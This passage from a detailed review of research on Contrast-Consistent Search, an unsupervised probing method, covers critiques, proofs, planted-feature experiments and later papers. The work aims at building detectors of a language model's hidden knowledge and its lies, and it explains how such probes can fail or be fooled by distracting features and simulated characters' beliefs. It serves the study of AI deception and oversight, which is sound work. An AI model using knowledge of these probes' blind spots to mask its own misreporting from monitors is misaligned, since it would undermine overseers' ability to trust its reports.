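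Levinstein and Herrmann also mention a better counterexample, "believed by most people". It has zero loss wherever most people have an opinion, even if they are mistaken. "Asserted by the text" also has zero loss wherever the text takes a position. On simple, well-known facts, every property in the table has the same values, so no amount of training on those facts could separate them. Researchers at Google DeepMind proved a more general result in December 2023.

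A defender of CCS could reply that the last row suggests a fix, similar to Burns's plan of using questions too hard for any person. If the training data included such questions, popular belief, unlike truth, would have a high loss on them. But this would help only if the model had answers to those questions, and simulated characters would still be a problem.

Levinstein and Herrmann also warned against reading the probe's outputs as the model's degrees of belief. Suppose a model is 60% sure of a statement. Outputs of 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty however confident the model is. At best, CCS could recover which statements a model accepts.

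### One model, three late layers

The experiments are weaker evidence than the argument. Levinstein and Herrmann changed the model, the format of the pairs and where the two texts in each pair differed all at once, so their results can't show which change made CCS fail. They argued that their pairs were closer to the examples in the CCS paper's main text than the film reviews used in its experiments were. That is fair, but a defender of the reported accuracies could answer that they apply only to the formats Burns and colleagues tested.

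The choice of layers is probably the biggest problem. Levinstein and Herrmann looked only at roughly the last nine layers because they assumed that a model evaluates truth after processing grammar and meaning. A commenter on the forum version recommended intermediate layers instead, because late ones seem to deal more with individual tokens. Azaria and Mitchell's results support this. In the version of their paper published that December, their probe's accuracy averaged 83% at the middle layer of LLaMA2-7B and 71% at the last.

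The paper also doesn't report how accurately LLaMA 30B classified the negated statements as true or false when prompted. CCS can only work if the model evaluates whether a statement is true, as Burns and colleagues had acknowledged. If LLaMA 30B didn't do this for the negated statements, the failure is partly due to the model.

Marks and Tegmark obtained much better results in October 2023 with LLaMA-2 models, very simple statements and activations taken from earlier layers at the full stop. In the two larger models, CCS probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", paired with the same sentence using "smaller", were more than 95% accurate on statements translating Spanish words. This test can't rule out that the probes detected likely text, because likelihood and truth were almost perfectly correlated on the Spanish statements. But it does show that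 CCS need not perform near chance on this family of models, as it had on LLaMA 30B. Marks and Tegmark accepted the conceptual point, and acknowledged that their simple statements could not separate truth from what people commonly believe.

The broader claim in the title, that there was still no lie detector for language models, has held up better. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on lies that open-source models had generated themselves. On unfamiliar cases, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to detect lies.

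### Whether a model has beliefs

Levinstein and Herrmann still left open whether language models have beliefs. They criticised two well-known arguments that models lack them, by Emily Bender and colleagues and by Murray Shanahan, which both start from the fact that a language model only predicts the next token. They replied that an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make one. Keeping track of what is true might similarly help a model predict text, but it might not, because accurate beliefs bring no advantage in some environments. They therefore considered the question largely empirical and wanted better probes to help answer it.

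Levinstein and Herrmann also asked what a probe would have to find for it to count as a belief. Suppose your uncle is always wrong about the stock market. You could make good forecasts by reversing his predictions, but those forecasts would not be his beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they required that a representation carry information about a property, that the system use it, and that it be capable of being wrong. Probe accuracy bears only on the first requirement.

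Marks and Tegmark tested the second by shifting a model's activations along a probe's direction and checking whether the model began to label false statements as true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it does true ones. The CCS direction did affect the models' answers, scoring 0.31 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion one. The difference of means, a simpler supervised method, found a direction with a larger effect, scoring 0.85 and 0.81.

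Levinstein and Herrmann proposed further experiments. In one, researchers would describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, then probe the statement that a ball drawn at random is purple. The right probability is 0.4, so they could test whether a probe recovers uncertainty as well as yes-or-no judgements.

### Help from the field, and a correction

In the forum version, Levinstein and Herrmann described themselves as "philosophers, not ML people", and their choice of test reflects their training. Formal theories of belief assign probabilities to propositions and to their negations, so anyone who starts from such a theory will check negations early. The statements Azaria and Mitchell had collected contained few negations.

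For their experiments, Levinstein and Herrmann relied on code and datasets that Azaria and Mitchell shared with them, and on the Center for AI Safety's computing cluster. The shared material included the data that exposed the weakness in Azaria and Mitchell's own probe. Levinstein and Herrmann also published their own code.

Their paper needed a correction too. The June preprint stated that normalisation had been ineffective and that the probes consistently learned to detect negation. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that linear probes could not separate the plain and negated statements after normalisation. The forum version limits the claim to probes with a hidden layer, and so does the journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models*, which credits Filan in a footnote. The correction did not change the probes' low accuracy, but it meant that negation could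 no longer explain the low accuracy of linear probes, which Burns and colleagues had used in their main experiments.

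## Google DeepMind's proofs and planted-feature tests, December 2023

The most extensive tests of CCS came from researchers who had hoped to use it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and Google Research, wrote on the Alignment Forum that they had spent a long time trying to build a deception detector. It would compare the knowledge CCS recovered from a model's activations with the model's claims. They had especially liked that CCS needs no labels, because people who label a model's knowledge can easily confuse what they know, what they think the model knows and what it actually knows.

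They never got CCS to work well enough for this. In a talk about *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Vikrant Varma recalled that the team had been "initially pretty optimistic" and then found several examples where CCS did much worse than expected. The team released the paper on 15 December 2023, a year and eight days after the first version of the CCS paper. It contains two proofs and five experiments.

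### A perfect loss for any labels

Suppose someone gives every question a label *h*, either 0 or 1, by any rule at all. Theorem 1 in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* states that there is a probe with a CCS loss of zero whose answers are exactly those labels. The proof constructs the probe. It outputs *h* for the "yes" text and 1 − *h* for the "no" text, so for every question

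consistency loss = (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0

confidence loss = (the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*)² = 0

The second line holds because *h* is either 0 or 1, so one of the two outputs is always 0. The averaged answer is (*h* + 1 − (1 − *h*))/2, which is *h*.

The labels in this example come from tossing a coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

| Question | Correct answer | Coin | p+ | p− | CCS loss | Probe's answer |
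|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | Heads | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is ice colder than steam? | Yes | Tails | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe gets two of the three questions wrong and still has a perfect loss. The three coins can land in eight ways, and each gives another probe with zero loss. For 600 questions, the size of the larger training sets in the original experiments, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ such probes, a number with 181 digits. (A real probe's sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but it can come as close as one likes.)

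Theorem 1 is more general than Levinstein and Herrmann's argument, which relied on properties of statements, such as being commonly believed. In the theorem, the label belongs to the question, and the probe gives opposite outputs to the question's two texts whatever the label means.

Theorem 2 extends the result to probes whose loss is not zero. For any probe and any set of labels, there is another probe that has the same loss and whose answers match the labels. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the label, the new probe replaces each of the two outputs with 1 minus that output. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, which mean "yes", become 0.1 and 0.8, which mean "no". The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases.

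The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01 because it is biased towards low outputs. The theorem therefore uses a symmetrical version, the square of the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−, which stays at 0.01. The conclusion also holds for the original loss, because swapping the two outputs also reverses the answer and leaves that loss unchanged.

So a low loss, even zero, doesn't show which division of the questions a probe has found. Farquhar and colleagues argue that if CCS works, it must be because of its inductive biases, meaning whatever in the training procedure, the type of probe and the prompts favours one solution over the others.

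The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that they can be linear or that training would find them. If someone tossed a coin in their office for each question, the model's activations would contain no trace of the results, so no probe could predict them for new questions, although one with enough weights could memorise them for the training questions. The ways of dividing the questions that matter in practice are those the model represents. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this gap in the theorems, but thought the burden of proof lay with the other side, since nobody had shown why linear probes should find knowledge rather than many other things.

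The CCS loss leaves more of this freedom than supervised training does, because it does not determine the answers even to the training questions. Labels do determine those answers, though a supervised probe with a perfect training score can still give any answer to a new question.

### Planting a feature

The team ran planted-feature tests to find out what CCS learns in practice. They added a known irrelevant feature to the data and checked whether each method found it instead of the truth. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter autoregressive model; T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had tested; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 with extra training in following instructions. They compared CCS with PCA on contrast differences and with k-means, which sorts the same differences into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and included random and supervised probes for comparison.

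In the first test, the team added "Banana" to the end of both texts in the contrast pair for a random half of the film reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods had classified the unmodified reviews well, but with the added words their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. CCS's results varied with the starting weights, and a substantial number of its 50 probes separated the two words perfectly.

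The effect was weaker elsewhere. On DBpedia, a dataset of short texts labeled by topic, PCA and k-means still found the correct answers on Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the correct answers and sometimes the planted words. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant overall. The supervised probe worked well in all the experiments, so the planted words had made something else more prominent without erasing the information about the correct answers.

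The team acknowledged that nobody would add "Banana" to a real dataset by accident. But a dataset might contain a pattern, such as questions that begin with either "What" or "Why", that researchers haven't noticed and so can't remove.

The second test was a little more realistic. The prompt described Alice, a fictional expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each review was followed by Alice's opinion, which the team had randomly set to positive or negative, then by the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. This time CCS did so consistently across seeds, and the results were similar at other layers.

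One mention of Alice's opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed several, and its main results use five. The team suspected that instruction tuning had made the model more robust.

Each text contains the word "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once at the end, and the CCS probe may detect only whether the two words match, not what Alice believes. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* notes in a footnote that this simpler explanation fits the results equally well. If it is right, CCS still failed, since the match has nothing to do with the review. But the experiment would then provide no evidence for the more serious worry, that CCS confuses a model's knowledge with a character's beliefs.

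### An opinion that Alice has not given

The third test addressed that worry more directly. Each prompt contained three worked examples in which Alice chose between two topics for a short text. In the modified version, Alice was an anti-capitalist who gave the wrong answer whenever the right one was "Company". The prompt then presented a new text without Alice's opinion. Half of the new texts were about companies. The team chose the probe's sign using only the other half, because otherwise a probe that followed Alice on companies might have had its answers reversed.

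Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's incorrect answers for companies and correct answers for everything else, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers for companies too, although a plot of the activations showed separate clusters for company and non-company texts.

This is the closest the paper comes to showing that CCS can find a simulated character's view, as Huben had feared, but there are two reasons for caution. The prompt states that Alice won't say "Company" in the next example, so her opinion is not very well hidden. The contrast pairs also end by stating that "Alice says" the first choice or the second. For a company text, it is true that Alice would give the wrong answer, so a probe that tracked the literal truth of the whole text would agree with Alice. The team wanted the probe to identify the topic, but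 the CCS loss does not favour that reading over the literal one.

The result also depends on using Chinchilla. On T5-11B, CCS mostly learned to tell companies from other topics, with or without the anti-capitalist prompt. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high in both cases. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried the same test on three other models and could not replicate the effect.

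Burns and colleagues' procedure might have produced a different outcome even on Chinchilla. They kept the probe with the lowest loss out of ten, while the DeepMind team reported every probe to measure how reliable the method was. The DeepMind team did not report whether the probes that followed Alice had a higher or lower loss than the others. If their loss was consistently higher, choosing by loss would have avoided the problem here, though Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect that in general. The team also trained without weight decay, and Roger had found that removing it reduced accuracy somewhat.

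Some experiments had no clear result. In one, described in their post, Farquhar and colleagues built a dataset of claims implying a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS would find the beliefs of people who hold that stance. The resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. They thought it likely that CCS had not found robust directions, and moderately likely that Chinchilla was too weak to detect the pattern or that their code had a bug. They were certain that some probes had failed to generalise from the training data to the data used to interpret them.

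Most of the team still gave their original hypothesis a 90–95% probability, and one member gave it 75%. They said they were less confident than before, but that is high confidence after a failed test. The failed test was the only experiment that looked for beliefs not spelled out in the prompt. The claim that CCS finds simulated beliefs therefore rests mainly on general reasoning about language models, while the claim that CCS finds irrelevant features has direct experimental support.

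### Instructions from Professor Smith

In the fourth experiment, the team compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose, with no planted feature. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The "professor" prompt added instructions for a Professor Smith to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. The "literal" prompt kept the instructions but left out the professor.

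On Chinchilla, the default prompt gave the lowest accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. Differences between prompts were less systematic on the other two models, and accuracy on T5-11B was mostly at chance. The team argued that if these methods detected knowledge, an instruction to read questions literally should make no difference. They also saw no principled way to choose a prompt, because researchers could pick the most accurate one only if they already had the correct answers.

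There is an alternative explanation that is kinder to CCS. The longer prompts may simply have caused Chinchilla to judge more often whether the answers were true, which CCS requires. A supervised probe can help to distinguish these explanations, because it shows whether information about the correct answers is present at all. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Mistral-7B, an open model, using a different set of true and false claims:

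| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| PCA on contrast differences | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Supervised probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts. So the correct answers were about as easy to read from this model's activations under the default prompt as under the others, and the wording mainly affected how much they stood out. This supports the DeepMind team's interpretation, at least for one model and one dataset.

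### Agreement between CCS and PCA

The last experiment tested whether CCS and PCA give the same answers to individual questions. Two methods can have the same accuracy and make quite different errors. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are *a* and *b*, they agree on a share of the questions equal to

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

With accuracies of 80% and 75%, for example, they would agree on 0.60 + 0.05 = 65% of the questions. The team averaged the agreement over ten CCS seeds, and it was higher than this formula predicts for every combination of model and dataset they tested. They took this as support for Emmons's view that the consistency loss adds little.

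But two methods can easily agree more often than the formula for independent methods predicts. Some questions are harder than others, and almost any two methods that read the same activations will tend to fail on the hard ones, even if they have little else in common. It would have been more informative to compare this agreement with the agreement between two separate CCS runs.

Other results from the same models are better evidence. On Chinchilla, k-means was roughly as accurate as CCS, often with a higher average and always with much less variation between seeds. K-means does not use the CCS loss, so that loss cannot be necessary for the accuracy.

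The team also suggested, less convincingly, that the results might apply to future methods, because two methods with such different motivations behaved alike. The derivation in Emmons's post shows that PCA on contrast differences also rewards consistency, although the paper describes PCA as ignoring the consistency structure entirely. The two methods share their contrast pairs, normalisation and much of their objective, so their agreement is weak evidence about a method that shares none of these.

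### How a linear probe could find "Banana"

The first experiment puzzled Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*. Both texts in a contrast pair end with the same planted word, so a probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Banana" would give 1 to both texts in a "Banana" pair. Those answers are as inconsistent as possible and have a loss of 2. Marks asked about this in the comments on the team's post, and Rohin Shah, a team member, replied.

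Shah explained that the probe had learned the exclusive-or of two features, the planted word and the answer word ("positive" or "negative"). An exclusive-or is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The table gives each feature a value of +1 or −1. Their product, in the last column, is −1 exactly when the features differ, so it carries the same information as their exclusive-or.

| End of the text | Answer word | Planted word | Product |
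|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| "positive. Shed" | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| "negative. Shed" | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The answer word averages +1 in the "positive" texts and −1 in the "negative" ones, so normalisation reduces it to zero everywhere. The planted word and the product both average zero within each group, so normalisation leaves them unchanged. CCS can't use the planted word, because it is the same in both texts of a pair. But the product has opposite signs in the two texts, as the loss requires, and its sign on the "positive" text shows whether the planted word is "Banana" or "Shed". A probe that reads the product is the probe from Theorem 1, with the planted word as the label.

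More normalisation would not easily fix this, because correctness is also a product of two features, the sentiment of the review and the answer word. A text is correct if a positive review ends in "positive" or a negative review ends in "negative". As Shah pointed out, CCS is supposed to find this product, so a procedure that removed all such products would also remove the truth.

All this assumes that the model represents the product along its own direction, which a linear probe can read. The product needs a separate direction because no weighted sum of the answer word and the planted word can reproduce it. Shah suggested that models do this because, with directions for two features and their exclusive-or, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of the two features with a weighted sum. He said the team had seen such directions in plots left out of the paper, but he did not claim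 that models represent every possible exclusive-or.

Marks found even this shocking, because it seemed to imply that ordinary probes should fail whenever the data changed slightly. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect feature *a* on data where a second feature *b* is always +1. On these data, *a* and the product *ab* are identical, so the probe might weight them equally and compute *a* + *ab* = 2*a*. If *b* later becomes −1, the probe computes *a* − *a* = 0 and does no better than chance. Yet probes often do generalise to new data. Shah answered that the model probably represents *a* more strongly than *ab*. If *a* has twice the weight of *ab*, the probe computes 2*a* − *a* = *a* on the new data and still gives the right answer.

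### Later tests of the exclusive-or

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, set out to prove Shah wrong but conceded that Shah had been right. The post appeared on 3 January, 19 days after the DeepMind paper. Marks took statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. In LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe could read the exclusive-or of the name and the word "not" with near-perfect accuracy, though a model has no obvious reason to compute it. The probe still could after Marks normalised the statements with and without "not" separately, much as CCS does with its two groups.

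He also repeated the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The probe could still detect the name and the word "not", but did no better than 75% on their exclusive-or. A probe can reach 75% without any exclusive-or direction by detecting whether at least one of the two features is present, which gives the right answer for three of the four combinations. The direction in the real model therefore seems to result from training.

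Commenters on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* reported mixed results. One combined the two names with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes for each feature were more than 90% accurate, but none exceeded 75% on the exclusive-or. Another found that probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. A third noticed that some of Marks's probes had scored below 50%. Marks attributed this to how he had split a fairly small dataset into training and test statements, and re-ran the probes on 10,000 new inputs.

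These results suggest that exclusive-or directions are common but not universal, which is close to what Shah had claimed. They do not explain why models have these directions. One proposal in the comments was that the directions arise incidentally. If the same parts of a model help to compute both features, the model may represent each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe could detect the difference.

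*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) offers some support for an accidental origin. Newgas trained small networks to detect every pair of active inputs among 100, and found that each neuron contributed to every output. A probe could read an exclusive-or from such a network even though nobody had trained it to compute one, but this took much larger weights than reading a single input. In the worked example, the squared weights on the four groups of neurons add up to about 267 for the exclusive-or and 46 for the single input. Training usually penalises large weights, so an ordinary probe would tend to learn to read the single input. This fits Shah's explanation of why probes generalise, although a toy network with 100 inputs is very different from a language model.

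Laurito and colleagues used the exclusive-or account to design a repair. They averaged the activations of the two texts in each pair, which cancels features with opposite values and keeps shared ones, such as the planted word. They then sorted the pairs into clusters using these averages and normalised each cluster separately. In a cluster where every text ends in "Banana", the product in the table above is +1 for all the "positive" texts and −1 for all the "negative" ones, so normalisation removes it. These are their results on film reviews with Mistral-7B:

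| Planted feature | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Normalisation by cluster | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The middle column shows a replication of the random-word experiment on a model from outside Google. With Alice's opinion, CCS again did little better than chance on sentiment, but only a few of its probes predicted the opinion instead. Alice's opinion often distracted other models too, though less than the DeepMind paper had reported. Low accuracy on the truth therefore doesn't show that a probe has learned the planted feature, so researchers need to measure accuracy on both.

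The gains from clustering are good evidence for the exclusive-or account, which predicts that this kind of normalisation should help. But the same account implies that the repair could fail, because both texts contain the same review and its sentiment is therefore also a shared feature. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, "positive" would be the correct answer throughout one cluster, and normalisation would remove information about correctness too. Laurito and colleagues acknowledged that their method depends on the averages containing no information about knowledge. They also found that it did not reduce sensitivity to prompts.

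### What would change the team's minds

Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. These numbers came from a poll of five of the six authors. The experiments are mostly relevant to the first figure. The second also depends on an argument about simulated agents, for which the team said it had conceptual reasons but no solid empirical evidence.

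The argument is against Burns's hope that a model has only a few truth-like features. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. A more capable system might also represent other highly capable agents. It might even represent a copy of itself that is wrong about a single claim, because imagining being wrong is a useful way to reason. These simulated beliefs would probably pass any consistency test that the system's own beliefs would pass.

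One commenter went further and argued that a model like Chinchilla, trained only to predict human text, has no knowledge of its own. On this view, everything in the model simulates people, and the closest thing to latent knowledge would be an average of human opinion. If so, no method could have found the model's own knowledge in these experiments. The experiments would still show that CCS can miss correct answers that a supervised probe can find.

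Farquhar and colleagues listed three findings that would make them substantially more optimistic about unsupervised methods based on consistency. One was a demonstration, from a model's internal mechanisms, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge. They thought this moderately plausible, but had tried and failed to think of a property that would distinguish the two. Another was an unsupervised loss whose logical structure gave a strong reason to expect it to identify the model's own knowledge. Their theorems show that the CCS loss lacks such a structure.

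The third condition was an objective way to tell whether the features a method recovers include the model's own knowledge. The team thought Burns and colleagues had provided no evidence that their method recovered it, and this was a main point of disagreement between them. A simulated person's beliefs could match the human labels on most datasets as well as the model's own knowledge could. The team wanted better test cases, and Mallen and Belrose had published a set of test models 13 days earlier. Those models can show whether a probe follows the accurate character or the inaccurate one, but both are characters, so even a perfect score would not show whether the probe had found the model's own knowledge.

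## How far the corrections reached later work

By the end of 2023, researchers using CCS could check their results in four ways with little effort. They could score probes with random weights, run PCA on the contrast differences, plant an irrelevant feature in the data, and settle the sign choice without labels. Four later papers give some idea of how many of these checks researchers adopted.

In 2024, Laurito and colleagues changed the normalisation step of CCS by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters first. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) replaced the training with a calculation that doesn't depend on random starting weights. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied CCS to harmful and harmless statements. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used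 CCS as a baseline for supervised probes. The table shows which checks each paper reports for CCS in its main text.

| Paper | Random probe | PCA on contrast differences | Planted feature | Sign chosen without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurito and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Not discussed |
| Schouten and Bloem | No | Yes | No, but they found an unplanted one | Not discussed |
| Sadiekh and colleagues | No | No | No, but they ran a control with a meaningless word | Not discussed |
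| Cho and colleagues | No | No | No | Not discussed |

Four papers are too few to estimate an adoption rate for the whole field, but none of them reports the random-probe baseline, which is the easiest of the four checks because it needs no training. Without it, some results are hard to interpret. For example, clustering raised CCS accuracy to 77% on film reviews with planted words. If it also raised the accuracy of random probes, the new normalisation was making correctness more prominent and the CCS loss was adding little. This is plausible because Tao and colleagues had found about the same accuracy for random probes on film reviews with a different model.

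The sign choice is a partial exception to the pattern. Some of Schouten and Bloem's test accuracies are as low as 45%, which the original scoring rule made impossible. They must have chosen the sign in another way, one that allowed a bad probe to score below chance.

### Consistency relative to spread

Schouten and Bloem tested what each half of the CCS loss contributes. They trained probes on the middle layer of Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points, then removed one term at a time on five datasets where CCS worked well. Average accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% with both terms, 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss, and 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss. The consistency loss, which is derived from the logic of negation, therefore mattered less than the confidence loss. This finding goes further than Emmons's argument.

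The confidence loss is supposed to stop a probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem removed it and blocked that solution in two other ways, by fixing the length of the weight vector and by removing directions in which the training data do not vary. Neither made up for its absence. They concluded that the confidence loss also pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot.

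For example, suppose both texts of a pair score 0.02 along some direction. The sigmoid turns both scores into 0.505, so the consistency loss is only about 0.0001, even though the texts fall on the same side of zero. Along a second direction the scores are 2 and −1.5, which become 0.88 and 0.18, and the consistency loss is 0.004. Minimizing the consistency loss alone would therefore select the first direction, where there is hardly any signal, over the second, where the two scores clearly have opposite signs.

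Schouten and Bloem's remedy is to measure consistency relative to the size of the scores. If *u* and *v* are the scores of the two texts, one version of their method finds the direction with the lowest

relative inconsistency = sum of (*u* + *v*)² / sum of (*u*² + *v*²)

This ratio is 0 when the scores are exactly opposite and 2 when they are equal. It is 2 for the first direction in the example and 0.04 for the second. The other version subtracts one sum from the other instead of dividing them. Since (*u* + *v*)² − (*u*² + *v*²) = 2*uv*, minimizing the difference gives the direction in which the products of paired scores are most negative overall. The midpoint-displacement loss of Fry and colleagues is equivalent to this version when λ is ½, so half of the reformulation had been in print for two years.

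How much the confidence loss matters may depend on the set-up. Tao and colleagues removed it without losing accuracy, although their use of dropout may have partly served the same purpose.

Both new versions matched CCS almost exactly on datasets where CCS gave the same result from every starting point. On the others, they usually fell between the best and worst CCS runs. The comparison with PCA was less favourable to Emmons's advice than earlier results had been. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the answer, PCA came within four points of the median CCS run on eight of nine datasets. When they read them at the full stop after it, PCA failed on three datasets where CCS worked very well:

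| Dataset, read at the full stop | CCS (median) | PCA | New method (subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 92% | 56% | 93% |
| Locations of cities | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |

PCA had found the right direction in all three cases but ranked it second or fourth. For Amazon reviews, the second direction was 92% accurate. Something else in the contrast differences varied more than correctness did, although nobody had deliberately added it. CCS's loss does seem to add something here, because it penalizes large scores of the same sign and PCA does not.

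Schouten and Bloem also identified a distracting feature in COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects on which CCS had a median accuracy of 55% and a maximum of 68%. The direction their method ranked first did no better than chance, so they looked at the questions with the most extreme scores. The two answers to these questions often differed in sentiment. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for example, one answer is that the guests were gracious and the other is that they went hungry. The top-ranked direction separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones, and the direction ranked second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. COPA was one of the original ten datasets, so the first CCS experiments already included a naturally occurring version of the "Banana" problem.

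The new method scores each direction for consistency, which can alert researchers to this. One direction stood out on Amazon reviews and two on COPA. But even a single prominent direction could represent a planted word or a character's opinion. Choosing the second direction on COPA also required labels, or at least a person to read the examples.

### Harmful and harmless statements

Sadiekh and colleagues applied CCS to a new question, whether a model's activations separate harmful statements from safe ones. A typical pair is "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, trained CCS on the resulting text, and tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters.

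Each pair of statements gives four probe outputs. Write *a* and *b* for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and *c* and *d* for the harmful statement followed by "Yes" and "No". Sadiekh and colleagues proposed two measures, both of which should be low:

polar consistency = ½[(*a* − *d*)² + (*b* − *c*)²] × sign(*a* − *c*) × sign(*d* − *b*)

contradiction index = *ac* + *bd*

Polar consistency compares the probe's agreement with the safe statement and its rejection of the harmful one, and becomes negative if the probe's preference changes between "Yes" and "No". The contradiction index is high when the probe agrees with both statements or rejects both. In one worked example, outputs of 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89 give a polar consistency of 0.001 and a contradiction index of 0.17.

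Reversing the sign of all the weights in this probe changes its outputs to 0.08, 0.92, 0.89 and 0.11, and both measures stay exactly the same. The paper interprets such a pattern as belief in harmful statements over safe ones. But the CCS loss doesn't determine the probe's sign, so the same model could appear to believe either set of statements depending on how training happened to turn out.

The measures also need a baseline. A probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4, the best constant under the CCS loss, has a polar consistency of 0 and a contradiction index of 0.32. On the larger models, layers with at least 75% accuracy had medians of 0.055 and 0.41, so the useless probe scores better on both measures. Its accuracy would show that it is useless, and Sadiekh and colleagues do report accuracy, but the new measures can't be interpreted without it.

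Their experiments addressed the problem with negation. In one dataset, all the pairs differed by negation, but "not" appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that only detected the word would have been right about 53% of the time. They also tried replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". On the larger models, this changed the two measures by 0.27 and 0.32 on average, compared with 0.03 and 0.07 when they switched between negated and reworded pairs.

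Sadiekh and colleagues took this as evidence that the measures reflect knowledge encoded in the model. The control does show that the probe's outputs depend on meaningful negation. But unlike a planted-feature test, which adds a feature that a good probe should ignore, this control removes a difference that any probe would need. Without "not", the two statements in a pair mean nearly the same thing, so a probe that tracked unpleasantness or social disapproval would also stop separating them.

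### CCS as a baseline and as a citation

Cho and colleagues tested several ways to detect correct answers to TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. The table compares the AUROC of CCS with those of supervised probes and the best of three methods that use the model's outputs.

| Model | Best output method | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
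| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

*The Confidence Manifold* describes these questions as breaking CCS. That fits the two small models, but on the larger ones CCS was much better than any output method and not far below the supervised probe. The main text doesn't explain how CCS was set up, so both readings are uncertain. For example, if the correct answer always came first in a pair, normalisation would have subtracted the difference that CCS needed to find.

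The papers that extended CCS all cite the criticism of it, but papers that mention CCS only in passing tend to repeat the original claim. Cho and colleagues cite CCS as evidence that activations contain truth-related signals, but cite neither the DeepMind study nor Levinstein and Herrmann. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) credit CCS with showing that models represent whether something is true even when they give the wrong answer. That claim rested on one model and one misleading prefix, but they mention no doubts about it where they cite CCS.

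The more general lesson about testing probes on new kinds of data has spread further. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann's negation results as a reason to prioritise performance on unfamiliar data.

### What activations add to a model's answers

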